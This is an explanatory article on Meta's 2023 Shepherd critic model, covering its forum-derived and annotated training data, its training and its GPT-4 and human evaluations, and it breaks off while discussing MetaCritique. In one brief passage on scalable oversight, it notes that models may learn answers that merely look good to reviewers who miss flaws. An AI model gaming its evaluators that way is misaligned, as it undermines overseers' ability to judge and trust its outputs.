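# Shepherd: Meta's language model trained to critique other models' answers

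## What a critic model is, and why Meta trained one in 2023

Shepherd is a language model that writes critiques of other language models' answers. Given a question and an answer, it writes a short assessment that identifies what is wrong with the answer and suggests how to improve it. A team at Meta AI, with Tianlu Wang and Ping Yu as joint first authors, described Shepherd in August 2023. The team chose the name because the model "guides LLaMAs"; LLaMA is the Meta model they built it from.

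*Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which someone asks for great investments "with no risk at all". The answer under review lists the stock market, mutual funds, bonds and real estate, and describes them all as free of risk. Shepherd's critique calls this inaccurate because these investments do involve some risk, and suggests certificates of deposit, government bonds or money market funds instead. The critique is decent but not perfect. No investment is entirely safe, so the question rests on a false premise, and the critique does not point this out. It recommends investments with "little to no risk", which is not quite what the questioner wanted.

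A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Shepherd is built on LLaMA-7B, which was small for its time. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that it has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. They trained it on a trillion tokens of public text, mostly web pages, with some Wikipedia, books, code and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Meta released the LLaMA models to researchers, and even the next larger model runs on a single graphics processor, so university groups could afford to experiment with them.

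A model fresh from this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions, let alone review other answers. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour. The Shepherd team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 8,000 critiques, most of them from online forums and the rest from paid annotators. Fine-tuning on so few examples probably changes what a model does with its knowledge more than it adds knowledge. A critic has to recognise a wrong answer before it can explain what is wrong, and LLaMA-7B had limited knowledge to draw on. Touvron and colleagues found that it solved 11% of GSM8K, a set of middle-school maths problems, while the largest LLaMA solved 51%.

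### Critiques, refinements and scores

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2024) compares correcting a model's output to treating a patient. The language model is the patient, and it turns a question $x$ into an answer $y$. A critic model is the doctor, and it takes $x$ and $y$ and returns feedback $c$. Refinement is the treatment, which takes $x$, $y$ and $c$ and returns a new answer. One model can do all three steps, or three models can do one each. Shepherd is mainly a critic, although some of its critiques end with a rewritten answer.

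The feedback $c$ can be a bare number, which a training procedure can use directly. To train ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank alternative replies, trained a second model on those rankings to score replies, and used the scores in further training. But a reader who saw only a score of 2 out of 7 for the investment answer wouldn't know whether the problem was the facts, the length or the tone. Pan and colleagues note that scores fit easily into training, while feedback in words can identify a specific error and suggest a fix.

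Written feedback can still be poor. Wang and colleagues' instructions to annotators include a word problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer under review miscalculates half of 48 as 22 and gives a total of 70. A good critique identifies the mistake in the first step, corrects 22 to 24 and changes the total to 72. Wang and colleagues reject the bare note "48/2=24" because it gives a correction without justifying it. For another problem, they reject the comment "Missing steps", which gives the type of error but not its location.

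One use of critiques is automatic repair, in which a model rewrites its answer in response to a critique, several times if necessary. Wang and colleagues mainly had this use in mind. They note that models still often produce false or incoherent text, and they expect repeated critique and refinement to make models more reliable.

The second purpose is to help people judge answers that are hard to judge alone. Developers train models partly on human verdicts, so a reviewer who overlooks a flaw may reward it, and the model may learn to write answers that merely look good. The field calls this problem scalable oversight, and Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) treat critiques as one approach to it in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their approach assumes that checking a critique is easier than checking the whole answer, much as confirming a bug in a program is easier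 than finding it. A former colleague of that OpenAI team described AI help in noticing subtle problems as a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems, in an Alignment Forum post titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*.

A human reviewer loses some time on a mistaken critique but can discard it. In automatic repair, no one is there to discard it, so a confident but wrong critique can turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.

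### From human-written critiques to ChatGPT's

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned large OpenAI models on critiques that human labelers wrote. They worked mostly on summaries of one aspect of a passage. In one example, the first answer to a question about a story's setting is a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the story is set in a video game, and the refined answer is a medieval kingdom in Minecraft.

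To test whether such critiques help people, the team gave labelers a question and a summary of a long passage, and asked them to find as many faults as they could. The labelers worked alone in half of the conditions, and in the rest they also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, or from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw in them.

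Labelers with help found about 50% more faults. This is weak evidence on its own, because someone shown eight plausible complaints may accept bad ones. The summaries with hidden flaws provide a better test, since their writers had recorded what each flaw was. Labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without (each ±5 points). The same writers judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers valid, against 73% from unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were not noticeably worse. These results suggest that the gain is real, though assisted labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

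Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques. When models rewrote their own summaries, the large ones improved them, while the small ones made little or no improvement. The researchers thought that models had only recently become big enough to critique realistic tasks, though they were not sure that the trend with size was fundamental. They also suspected that even large models could sometimes tell that an answer was flawed but fail to describe the flaw. If so, better training for critique might help models express what they already know.

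Six months later Anthropic used critiques to reduce human labelling. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an assistant trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it requests designed to draw out bad behaviour. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify ways in which its reply was harmful or illegal, and it wrote that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. Told to rewrite the reply, it advised against the hacking. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision per request, each using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and fine-tuned a model on the revised replies. People wrote the principles and a few worked examples, but did not label which replies were harmful.

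To test whether critiques improved the revisions, Bai and colleagues also asked the model to revise its replies without critiquing them first. Critiques made small models' revisions more harmless but made no noticeable difference for large models. The team found many of the critiques from its 52-billion-parameter model inaccurate or overstated, even though the revisions were generally better than the original replies. A good revision is therefore weak evidence of a good critique, because the model may just be responding to the instruction to remove harmful content.

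This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that small models gain little from refinement, because the two teams made different comparisons. OpenAI tested whether a rewritten summary was better than the original, while Anthropic tested whether a rewrite with a critique was better than a rewrite without one. The tasks also differed, and removing an offensive suggestion probably takes less understanding than repairing an inaccurate summary. Neither result establishes how much a separate critic of 7 billion parameters could contribute.

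By 2023 researchers were also getting models to critique answers without special training. In Self-Refine, a method from Aman Madaan and colleagues, a single model answers, criticises its own answer and revises it, using only prompts. This is easy to set up, but the quality of the critique depends entirely on what the model can already do, which is a serious limitation for a model the size of LLaMA-7B.

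Ye, Jo and colleagues (2023), at the Korean university KAIST, tried to train the same habit into small models with *SelFee*. They had ChatGPT answer a large collection of instructions, comment on its own answers and revise them until it judged that no further revision was necessary. For some problems, including those in maths and coding, they showed ChatGPT the correct answer while it wrote its comments. They then fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 178,000 of the resulting examples. SelFee writes an answer, a critique and, if the critique calls for one, a revision in one continuous output.

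Requiring more revisions seemed to help. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 7B SelFee model with at least three revisions scored 101.4 relative to ChatGPT, while the 13B model with no required revisions scored 98.2. The test had only 80 questions, and Ye and colleagues advised readers to treat the claims with caution. They also reported that SelFee lagged behind ChatGPT in maths, reasoning, factual accuracy and coding, the areas where a critic would be most useful.

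### The gap, and the three models for comparison

Wang and colleagues thought that small open models were still poor critics. They reported that Alpaca, a LLaMA model from Stanford, tended to praise whatever answer it received, while SelFee tended to give vague advice or answer the question itself instead of critiquing the response. They wanted a critic that could point to specific errors across many subjects, and they focused on better examples of critiques.

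Alpaca's critique of the answer to the investment question illustrates the first complaint. It calls the answer comprehensive and praises its "clear explanations and examples", though the answer is one sentence and contains neither. SelFee's critique is better than the general description suggests. It correctly objects that there is always some risk, but then advises thorough research and complains that the answer lacks specific information. ChatGPT's critique is arguably the best of the four, because it states that every investment carries risk and so corrects the question as well as the answer. Only Shepherd's critique proposes concrete alternatives. The team selected this example for the paper, so it is weak evidence of how often each model behaves in these ways.

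Wang and colleagues compared Shepherd with Alpaca, SelFee and ChatGPT. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started from 175 human-written instructions and answers, and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 more in the same style. (Wang and colleagues say this data came from ChatGPT, which differs from the Stanford team's account.) Generating the examples cost less than $500, and fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on them took three hours and cost less than $100. The examples teach a model to follow instructions in general and were not designed to teach critique. Taori and colleagues also warned that Alpaca often states falsehoods.

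The comparison used the 7B version of SelFee, which has the same base model as Alpaca and Shepherd, so differences among the three should come mostly from fine-tuning. However, SelFee was trained to comment on answers it had just written, and in the Shepherd tests it commented on answers from elsewhere. This change of task may explain some of its vagueness.

ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* identifies as the model in the ChatGPT product of March 2023. OpenAI (2022) had fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on conversations in which human trainers played both sides, then trained it further on the rankings described above. It was a general assistant, not specifically trained as a critic, and OpenAI acknowledged that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. Because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the base model, comparing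 Shepherd with ChatGPT cannot separate the effect of the training data from that of the base model. The comparison is still useful in practice because ChatGPT was what most people in 2023 would have used for a critique.

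## How Shepherd's training data was made and the model trained

Wang and colleagues trained Shepherd on roughly 8,000 critiques. Paid annotators wrote 1,317 of them, and the other 6,700 or so were comments from Stack Exchange and Reddit in which people corrected each other.

### Critiques from online forums

Reddit question threads already have roughly the structure needed for critique data. Wang and colleagues treated the post's title and subtitle as the question, a top-level comment as the answer, and a reply to that comment as the critique.

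The team used only the English content from Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer communities, including Stack Overflow for programmers. Users can leave short comments under an answer. According to Meta Stack Exchange's *How do comments work?*, a help page on the network's discussion site, users should comment to request clarification, offer constructive criticism or add minor information, not to post bare verdicts like "great answer". These comments are therefore likely to be closer to critiques than ordinary forum chat is.

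Reddit needed more selection because many of its nearly 140,000 active communities, called subreddits, are for entertainment, and many posts share jokes or news instead of asking anything. The team used Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, to collect data from 16 subreddits with more formal discussion. They cover academia, anthropology, baking, cars, cooking, medicine, engineering, history, human resources, philosophy, physics, general science, science fiction, social science, veterinary medicine and simple explanations of anything (r/explainlikeimfive). The team may have started from the list for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset on Hugging Face, whose 18 subreddits are Shepherd's 16 plus r/changemyview and r/legaladvice.

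Good questions and answers were easy to find, but many of the replies were useless as critiques. Wang and colleagues wanted replies that either suggested improvements to a largely correct answer or corrected an inaccurate one. They first searched for keywords such as "agree", "indeed" and "you're right" for suggestions, and "wrong", "incorrect" and "beg to differ" for corrections. This method is crude, since a reply like "You're right, thanks" contains a keyword but no suggestion. A keyword can also appear in a phrase that means the opposite, as "agree" does in "disagree" and "wrong" does in "not wrong", and the paper does not explain how the team handled this.

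The team also collected replies that came before an edit to the answer, because the reply may have prompted the edit. An edit is probably a better sign of a useful critique than a keyword. However, the edited answer may no longer contain the mistake, so a good training example needs the original version. Wang and colleagues do not say which version they used.

A reply can look like a critique and still be mistaken, so the team then used votes as a rough check on accuracy. The score of a post or comment is its upvotes minus its downvotes. For a suggestion, the team wanted the answer to score at least 10 and the reply at least 2. (The printed rule removes examples where the answer scores below 10 "and" the reply scores below 2, which literally keeps an example if either score is high enough, but the team's explanation makes clear that they wanted both.) For a correction, the reply had to score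 above 2 and higher than the answer.

The team kept only the highest-scoring critique from each post to maintain diversity. They then filtered out profanity and removed examples with links, images or videos, along with comments that asked about the original question instead of discussing the answer.

In an invented thread, someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. An answer recommending six minutes has a score of 40, and one recommending twelve has a score of 3.

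| Reply | Answer (score) | Reply's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My gran does it by ear." | Six minutes (40) | 15 | Removed: no keyword |
| "Indeed, and salt the water." | Six minutes (40) | 1 | Removed: reply's score below 2 |
| "Agreed, but add a minute if the eggs are from the fridge." | Six minutes (40) | 5 | Passes the vote filter, but another critique has a higher score |
| "That's wrong, twelve minutes gives a hard yolk. Try six." | Twelve minutes (3) | 9 | Kept |

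The last reply becomes a training example, together with the question and the twelve-minute answer. The advice about cold eggs is just as useful, but the team allowed only one critique per post.

If the twelve-minute answer had a score of 30, the rule would exclude the same correction. It excludes corrections of popular mistakes unless the correction becomes even more popular, although a critic could help most with popular mistakes. The choice is defensible because a looser rule would have let in more mistaken corrections. But Shepherd's training data probably included few corrections of answers that most readers found convincing.

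The profanity rule seems to be misstated. Wang and colleagues write that they eliminated comments with a profanity score lower than 0.8. The documentation for the tool they used, PyPI's *Alt-profanity-check*, defines the score as the probability that a text is offensive. It gives a harmless sentence a score of 0.09 and "go to hell, you scum" a score of 0.76. Taken literally, the rule would discard nearly all polite comments and keep the worst insults. The team almost certainly meant to remove comments scoring above 0.8, though that would still keep the insult scored at 0.76.

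### Critiques from paid annotators

For the human-annotated data, Wang and colleagues started from ten main datasets. Eight involve reasoning: GSM8K (maths problems), Proofwriter (logic puzzles), PIQA (everyday physical tasks), CosmosQA and ECQA (common sense), and Entailment Bank, e-SNLI and Adversarial NLI (whether or why one statement follows from others). The other two, DeFacto and a collection of GPT-3 summaries, contain summaries of news articles.

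Each example needed a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer to critique. PIQA, CosmosQA and DeFacto already had suitable candidates. For the GPT-3 summaries, the team treated the summary human raters liked best as correct and the one they liked least as the candidate. For the other six datasets, the team prompted LLaMA-65B or LIMA-30B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, to reason step by step, hoping to get plausible mistakes. They then checked the results by hand.

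The annotators worked for a contractor, RWS Moravia. Wang and colleagues call them experts, but the stated qualifications are native English, strong writing skills and at least a high-school education, so their expertise seems to be in annotation rather than in the subjects covered. The contractor quoted $8 per example. At that price, the 1,317 final examples would have cost about $10,500. The Stanford team had paid less than one cent for each of Alpaca's machine-written examples.

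One annotator handled each example, and a further human check followed. The annotator read the question, the correct answer and the candidate, selected the types of error in the candidate and wrote a critique for each. The instructions were to locate the error, explain why it was wrong and describe how to fix it, without copying the correct answer. Annotators could ignore minor problems like missing punctuation. They had six error types to choose from:

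- **Arithmetic:** a mistake in a calculation.
- **Coherence and deduction:** steps that are missing, contradict each other or do not follow, or a summary without a clear topic.
- **Consistency with context:** a quantity, characteristic or name that does not match the question.
- **Veracity:** wrong or irrelevant information that does not appear in the context.
- **Redundancy:** repeated or unnecessary information.
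- **Commonsense:** a failure to respect something everyone knows, such as that ducks are birds.

If the answer had no errors, annotators still had to write a critique confirming this.

The team later removed all critiques about redundancy and consistency with context because it found them unhelpful. Removing the consistency critiques is a little surprising. In the guidelines' example, Anakin catches 10 fish in the question but 5 in the answer, which seems like the kind of specific error a critic should find. The team also discarded examples that annotators had flagged as too complex or as having an error in the supposedly correct answer. When an annotator found several types of error, the team joined the comments into one paragraph with words like "Firstly" and "Besides".

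GSM8K supplied 431 of the final examples, or about a third. PIQA supplied 246, Proofwriter 162 and Entailment Bank 11. The ten datasets together supplied 1,299 examples. The other 18 presumably come from other datasets, from which the team took one or two examples each for variety. Coherence and deduction was the most common error type in all ten datasets. Even in GSM8K, it made up 63% of the errors, compared with 33% for arithmetic.

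These percentages cover only errors, so they do not show how many critiques confirm that an answer is right. This matters because a critic trained mostly on wrong answers could learn to find fault with everything.

The annotators could also see the correct answer and had instructions to rely on it instead of looking facts up, but Shepherd's training examples contain only the question, the candidate answer and the critique. Training therefore teaches the model to write definite corrections even where it may not know the right answer, which could make it sound more certain than it should.

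Wang and colleagues print two very different critiques, one from each source. On Stack Overflow, someone asks when Internet Explorer will support "border-radius", a setting that gives web page elements rounded corners. Another person answers that there are no plans for it in version 8 and no public plans beyond that. The critic begins "You are obviously wrong", argues that version 9 should support the feature and ends "Someone pls kill IE". The annotator critiques an answer that lists "baking power" in a recipe for clay made from cornstarch and baking soda. The annotator identifies this as the wrong ingredient, guesses that the writer meant baking powder and explains that the recipe needs baking soda.

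The annotator's critique is clearer and more polite, but anyone could have written it by comparing the question with the answer. The Stack Overflow comment is rude and overstated, since the answer may well be right about version 8. But it adds a relevant fact that the answer lacks. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the community data as a whole was more informative and diverse than the human-annotated data, but less formal.

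### Training and choosing a checkpoint

The team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on both kinds of critique, using one template for all of them. At each training step, the model processed 64 examples, and the AdamW algorithm adjusted its parameters. The learning rate, which controls the size of these adjustments, was 0.00001, and each example could be up to 2,048 tokens long.

The full run lasted 3,000 steps. With about 8,000 examples, the number of passes over the data was

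$$\frac{3000 \times 64}{8000} = 24.$$

This much repetition risks overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning to handle new ones. *VIS-Shepherd* (2025), which trained a later critic for data visualisations, made only one pass over 2,500 critiques for this reason. The comparison is not exact, because *VIS-Shepherd* used a different base model and reached the same learning rate after a warm-up of 10 steps, while Shepherd's warm-up lasted 2,000 steps, or 16 passes. Adjustments to the model are smaller during a warm-up, so Shepherd's 24 passes probably had less effect than 24 passes at the full learning rate would have had.

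Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 50 steps and chose the final model from these 60 checkpoints. They read the critiques each checkpoint wrote for 20 examples held out of the training data, and picked the three checkpoints that seemed best at identifying errors or making constructive suggestions. They then prompted GPT-4 to rate critiques on the same 20 examples and used its ratings to choose one of the three. The paper does not report which step the final checkpoint came from, so 24 passes through the training data is an upper limit.

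Twenty examples are very few for choosing a checkpoint. One that writes a good critique 60% of the time could easily score 50% or 70% by chance, so the chosen checkpoint may have been no better than the others. GPT-4 judged both the checkpoints and the finished model. If it tends to give higher scores to a certain style of critique regardless of accuracy, this selection could have inflated Shepherd's later scores, though probably not by much with only three candidates.

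### Better data or more data

To find out how much the human-annotated data contributed, Wang and colleagues trained versions of Shepherd on all the community data plus 100, 600 or 1,300 human-annotated examples. They used GPT-4 to compare the versions' critiques on CritiqueEval, their own set of 52 Reddit questions. The critiques improved with more human-annotated examples. The team concluded that more data helps when it is good, and that their data was more useful for training a critic than SelFee's much larger set.

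The experiment does not separate the effects of data quality and quantity, because each larger version had both more examples and a higher share of human-annotated ones. A better test would have included a version with 1,200 extra forum critiques instead of human-annotated ones. Still, going from 100 to 1,300 human-annotated examples enlarges the whole dataset by less than a fifth. It would be somewhat surprising if adding that many forum critiques made a noticeable difference, so quality probably explains part of the gain.

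It is less clear what the extra examples taught the model. Much of the human-annotated data covers maths and logic, while the test questions come from Reddit, so the improvement probably did not come from learning relevant facts. The model may have learned to write clearer critiques, and GPT-4 may have rated them higher for their clarity even when they were no more accurate.

The comparison with SelFee is harder to interpret, because SelFee's examples differed from Shepherd's in source and task as well as in number.

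*Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) reports a fairer test, though not of Shepherd's data. The researchers fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on several critique datasets, including their own, and compared the results on benchmarks such as CriticEval, which is unrelated to Shepherd's CritiqueEval. Before this training, the model scored 3.73 on CriticEval's subjective rating of feedback. Training on the researchers' own dataset raised the score to 5.71, while training on UltraFeedback, which is over eight times larger, raised it only to 4.42. Training on Feedback-Collection, which is over three times larger than the researchers' dataset, lowered it to 2.54. The researchers had an interest in their own dataset doing well, but the drop with Feedback-Collection is evidence against the idea that more critiques are always better.

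### What Meta released

Meta published the human-annotated data on GitHub, including the raw annotations, the processed training examples and the script that converts one into the other. The data has a non-commercial licence (CC-BY-NC 4.0), according to the repository description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

Meta does not appear to have released Shepherd's weights, the parameter values needed to run it. The repository's description does not mention them, and the whole repository is 1.84 megabytes, while a model of Shepherd's size needs about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The Shepherd-13b model on Hugging Face is a different model that other developers fine-tuned on the Shepherd data.

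There is also no sign that Meta released the community data. The description covers only the human-annotated examples, and as of the index's last check in March 2024, the repository had not changed since 10 August 2023, two days after the paper came out. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists Shepherd as an open critique dataset with 1,317 critiques by human annotators, which matches the human-annotated part alone.

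Other researchers therefore have only about a sixth of Shepherd's training examples. They could collect similar forum critiques using the published keywords and vote thresholds, but they would have to guess how the team handled profanity and edited answers. They cannot retrain Shepherd exactly or repeat the experiment with different amounts of human-annotated data.

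## How Shepherd was judged, and how far the judgments can be trusted

Wang and colleagues compared Shepherd's critiques with those of Alpaca, SelFee and ChatGPT on 352 test items, each a question with an answer to review. GPT-4 and human raters judged the critiques both by choosing the better of two and by rating each one from 1 to 7.

Six public datasets supplied 50 items each. AlpacaFarm and FairEval contain general requests to a chatbot, OBQA has elementary science questions, PIQA has questions about everyday physical tasks, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The sixth dataset is listed as CommonsenseQA in the paper's text but as CosmosQA in its results tables, so it is unclear which was used. CosmosQA was also a source of Shepherd's training examples.

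The other 52 items form CritiqueEval, which the team built in case ChatGPT had seen the public datasets in training. Its questions are highly upvoted Reddit posts from June 2022 to June 2023, after the training data of both ChatGPT and Shepherd ended. The team collected the highest- and lowest-voted answers to each question but does not say which one the critics reviewed.

Wang and colleagues explained in a Hugging Face comment that Alpaca generated the answers being critiqued. This presumably applies only to the public datasets, since CritiqueEval's answers came from Reddit users. Alpaca was therefore mostly critiquing its own answers, which makes it a rather easy baseline for Shepherd to beat.

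### The two scoring methods

Under the instructions for the 1–7 scale, a critique that reaches the wrong verdict on an answer cannot score above 3, however good its advice is.

| Score | If the answer is wrong | If the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Highlights the most important errors and gives very actionable suggestions | Confirms the answer and gives very useful suggestions |
| 6 | Confirms that the answer is wrong and identifies the most important errors | Confirms the answer and gives useful suggestions |
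| 5 | Confirms that the answer is wrong but misses the important errors | Confirms the answer and gives less useful suggestions |
| 4 | Correct verdict | Correct verdict |
| 3 | Vague verdict, or an attempt to answer the question instead | The same |
| 2 | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict |
| 1 | Random text or a repetition of the answer | The same |

In pairwise comparison, the judge picked the critique that "can point out key errors" or provide constructive suggestions, and could also choose neither. These instructions do not mention the verdict. A judge who does not know the right answer could easily mistake a confident list of invented errors for key errors.

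GPT-4 rated each critique separately, while human raters saw all the critiques of an answer together and rated them relative to each other. Wang and colleagues call these raters crowd workers in one place and expert annotators in another. They do not report how many people judged each item or how often the raters agreed, though they acknowledge that more annotators would have improved the study.

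### Win rates

The table gives Shepherd's average win rate against each other model. Ties seem to count as half a win, since some percentages on 50-item datasets are odd, which whole wins alone could not produce.

| Opponent | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| SelFee | 53.0% | 59.7% |
| ChatGPT | 56.0% | 49.6% |

(The 72.4% is probably a misprint, as the results for the separate datasets average about 75%.)

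Some of these results could be due to the choice of items. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error on 352 items is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{352}} \approx 0.052,$$

or about 5 percentage points. GPT-4's 53% against SelFee is therefore compatible with a tie, and its 56% against ChatGPT is only just outside the margin. GPT-4 had also helped choose Shepherd's final checkpoint, which could have given Shepherd a small advantage with this judge. The human preference for Shepherd over SelFee is more convincing. It is also a good result for Shepherd's training data, because SelFee had the same base model, over 20 times as many examples, and 41 of the test questions in its training set.

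In the human evaluation, Shepherd tied with ChatGPT overall, but the results differed between datasets. Shepherd won about 47% of comparisons on the six public datasets and 66.3% on CritiqueEval. CritiqueEval has only 52 items, so the margin of error there is about 14 points, but even the low end of that range is above 50%.

Wang and colleagues take the CritiqueEval result as evidence that Shepherd generalises, since none of the models had seen the questions. If ChatGPT had an unfair advantage on the public datasets, CritiqueEval would be the fairer test. But CritiqueEval also resembles Shepherd's training data much more closely than the public datasets do. Many of Shepherd's training critiques were replies to Reddit answers, as were its CritiqueEval critiques, so the new questions are a fairly weak test of generalisation. Familiarity can't fully explain Shepherd's results, though, because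 it also trained on PIQA examples and won only 43% of the human comparisons with ChatGPT there.

### Ratings from 1 to 7

The human ratings show how Shepherd and ChatGPT could tie while making different mistakes. ChatGPT's critiques typically scored 4, for a correct verdict with little useful advice. Shepherd received more 7s than ChatGPT, but also more 2s, the score for a wrong verdict. Most of Alpaca's critiques scored 2, and SelFee's typically scored 3, for being vague or for answering the question instead of critiquing the answer.

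An average score doesn't show how consistent a critic is. A critic that scores 7 half the time and 2 the other half averages 4.5, so it ranks above one that always scores 4. A person who can recognise bad critiques might prefer the first critic, but the second is probably safer for repairing answers automatically.

Alpaca praised nearly every answer and scored low. If most of its verdicts were wrong, most of the answers must have been flawed, and a critic that found fault with everything would get most verdicts right. Wang and colleagues do not report how often Shepherd rejected a correct answer, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from recognising errors and how much from a tendency to criticise any answer.

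The printed averages for the human ratings contain a more basic problem:

| Critic | GPT-4's average | Human average, as printed | Human average, from the separate datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 4.69 | 2.91 | 2.82 |
| SelFee | 5.49 | 3.84 | 3.60 |
| ChatGPT | 6.25 | 4.59 | 4.31 |
| Shepherd | 5.37 | 4.41 | 4.55 |

None of the four printed averages of the human ratings matches the scores for the separate datasets. ChatGPT's printed average is higher than its best score on any dataset (4.56), which is impossible if those scores are right. Recalculating the averages from the dataset scores puts Shepherd ahead of ChatGPT, reversing the printed order.

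The recalculated averages may also be wrong, because the mistake could be in the separate scores. According to the table's caption, ChatGPT is generally better on the public datasets, which fits the human win rates, but in the table it is ahead on only one of the six. Wang and colleagues had not posted a corrected version by October 2024. The human ratings are therefore consistent with a rough tie, but they cannot show which model was slightly better.

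GPT-4's averages do match its scores for the separate datasets, and they produce a different ranking. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4 slightly preferred Shepherd to both SelFee and ChatGPT. When it rated each critique on its own, it scored Shepherd just below SelFee and almost a full point below ChatGPT.

### The case for pairwise comparison

Wang and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison and give three reasons to distrust GPT-4's separate ratings. The first is that GPT-4 rated almost everything highly. It gave Alpaca an average of 4.69, which would mean that most of Alpaca's verdicts were correct, but people found most of them wrong. This is a serious failure because the scale mainly measures whether the verdict is correct.

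Their second reason is that GPT-4 seemed to score critiques higher when they followed a certain format. SelFee's critiques often suggested adding examples even when an answer already had plenty, and GPT-4 routinely gave such critiques high scores, while people usually did not. This reason also seems right, but pairwise comparison may not fully solve the problem, because SelFee won 47% of its comparisons with Shepherd when GPT-4 judged and about 40% when people did.

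The third reason, that GPT-4's ratings were too close together to separate good critics from bad ones, is weaker. The gap between the best and worst printed averages was 1.56 points for GPT-4 and 1.68 for people, so GPT-4 separated the models about as widely as people did, though it ranked them differently.

The team also argues that GPT-4's pairwise choices align well with human ones. This is roughly true for the averages but less so for individual datasets. GPT-4 preferred Shepherd to ChatGPT on PIQA (66%) but not on TruthfulQA (48%), while people had the opposite preferences (43% and 52%). Both judged critiques of the same answers, so the choice of items cannot explain the disagreement.

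### Three critiques and their scores

The paper includes several examples of what could go wrong. In one, the question is how many games a football team won if it played 22 and won 8 more than it lost. The right answer is 15, and the answer under review is 22. The critique calls 22 correct, then subtracts 8 from 22 and concludes that the team won 14 games. It deserves a 2 for its wrong verdict, but GPT-4 gave it a 5 on the grounds that it "clearly confirms that the answer is wrong". GPT-4 had been given the right answer, so its mistake was misreading the critique.

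In another example, someone asks what frogs eat. The answer being critiqued lists insects and other small invertebrates, plus fruits, vegetables and nectar for some species. The dataset's reference answer mentions only insects. Alpaca, SelFee and ChatGPT accept the longer answer, while Shepherd calls it inaccurate, which presumably counts as correct.

Shepherd's reasons are worse than its verdict. It claims that some frog species eat mainly plants, fruits and vegetables, and that a few live on nectar. But de-Oliveira-Nogueira, Souza and colleagues (2023) point out in *Between fruits, flowers and nectar* that nearly all frogs are carnivorous after metamorphosis. Their paper is about an exception, a Brazilian tree frog that eats fruit. Scientific American describes it as one of the few amphibians known to do so, and reports that researchers saw one enter a flower in search of nectar. The original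 answer was partly right about "some species", though misleading about frogs in general. Following the critique would make it worse, because Shepherd's rewritten answer turns the rare exceptions into whole groups of plant-eating frogs and lists worms among the "insects and arthropods".

The question in the last example is whether any papers have two or more authors with the same full name. The answer offers searches for people called Frank Frank, John John and William William, which doesn't answer the question. SelFee and ChatGPT both praise the answer. Shepherd begins "I'm not sure if the answers to my questions are right" and then explains what "I'm looking for", as if it had asked the question. It probably learned to do this from forum threads, where the person who asked often replies to an answer.

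GPT-4 gave SelFee 6, ChatGPT 4 and Shepherd 2. Wang and colleagues attribute these scores to a gap in GPT-4's knowledge and say only Shepherd found the error. GPT-4's ranking is clearly wrong, but the praise for Shepherd is generous. Shepherd's critique rules out authors with "the same first name" and "the same last name", which is what sharing a full name means. The critique suggests that the answer is based on a misunderstanding of the question but does not explain the misunderstanding, so a 3 for vagueness seems fair.

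People also had difficulty judging some critiques. One answer attributes the body odour of elderly people to a compound called nonenal, and the critique replaces this with nonanal. According to background information from Wang and colleagues, one study pointed to 2-nonenal, while another did not detect it but found more nonanal in older people. The critique is too confident, but a rater would need to look up the research to notice. The human raters could search online, which helps, but their judgments are also an imperfect standard.

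### An outside check on GPT-4's judgments

In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) tested versions of both GPT-4 scoring methods against an alternative called MetaCritique, which replaces one overall judgment with many small ones. GPT-4 first writes a reference answer and a reference critique, then splits each critique into short statements. Precision is the share of a critique's statements that are true. Recall is the share of the reference critique's statements that the critique covers. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so a critique needs high precision and high recall to score well.

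One of their examples is a sentence with a missing name. Kevin can do more physically than Nick because one of the two is in bed with an injury, and the task is to fill in which one. The missing name is Nick, but the answer under review is Kevin. A critique from the open model Vicuna-33B calls this correct and asks for a clearer explanation. Five of its seven statements count as true, and it covers two of the five statements in the reference critique, so

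$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{5}{7} \times \frac{2}{5}}{\frac{5}{7} + \frac{2}{5}} = \frac{20}{39} \approx 0.51.$$

(The paper prints 10/39, omitting the 2 in its own formula.) On the 1–7 scale, the same critique would score 2 because its verdict is wrong. MetaCritique counts the verdict as one of seven statements, which seems far too lenient for a critic whose main job is to catch wrong answers.

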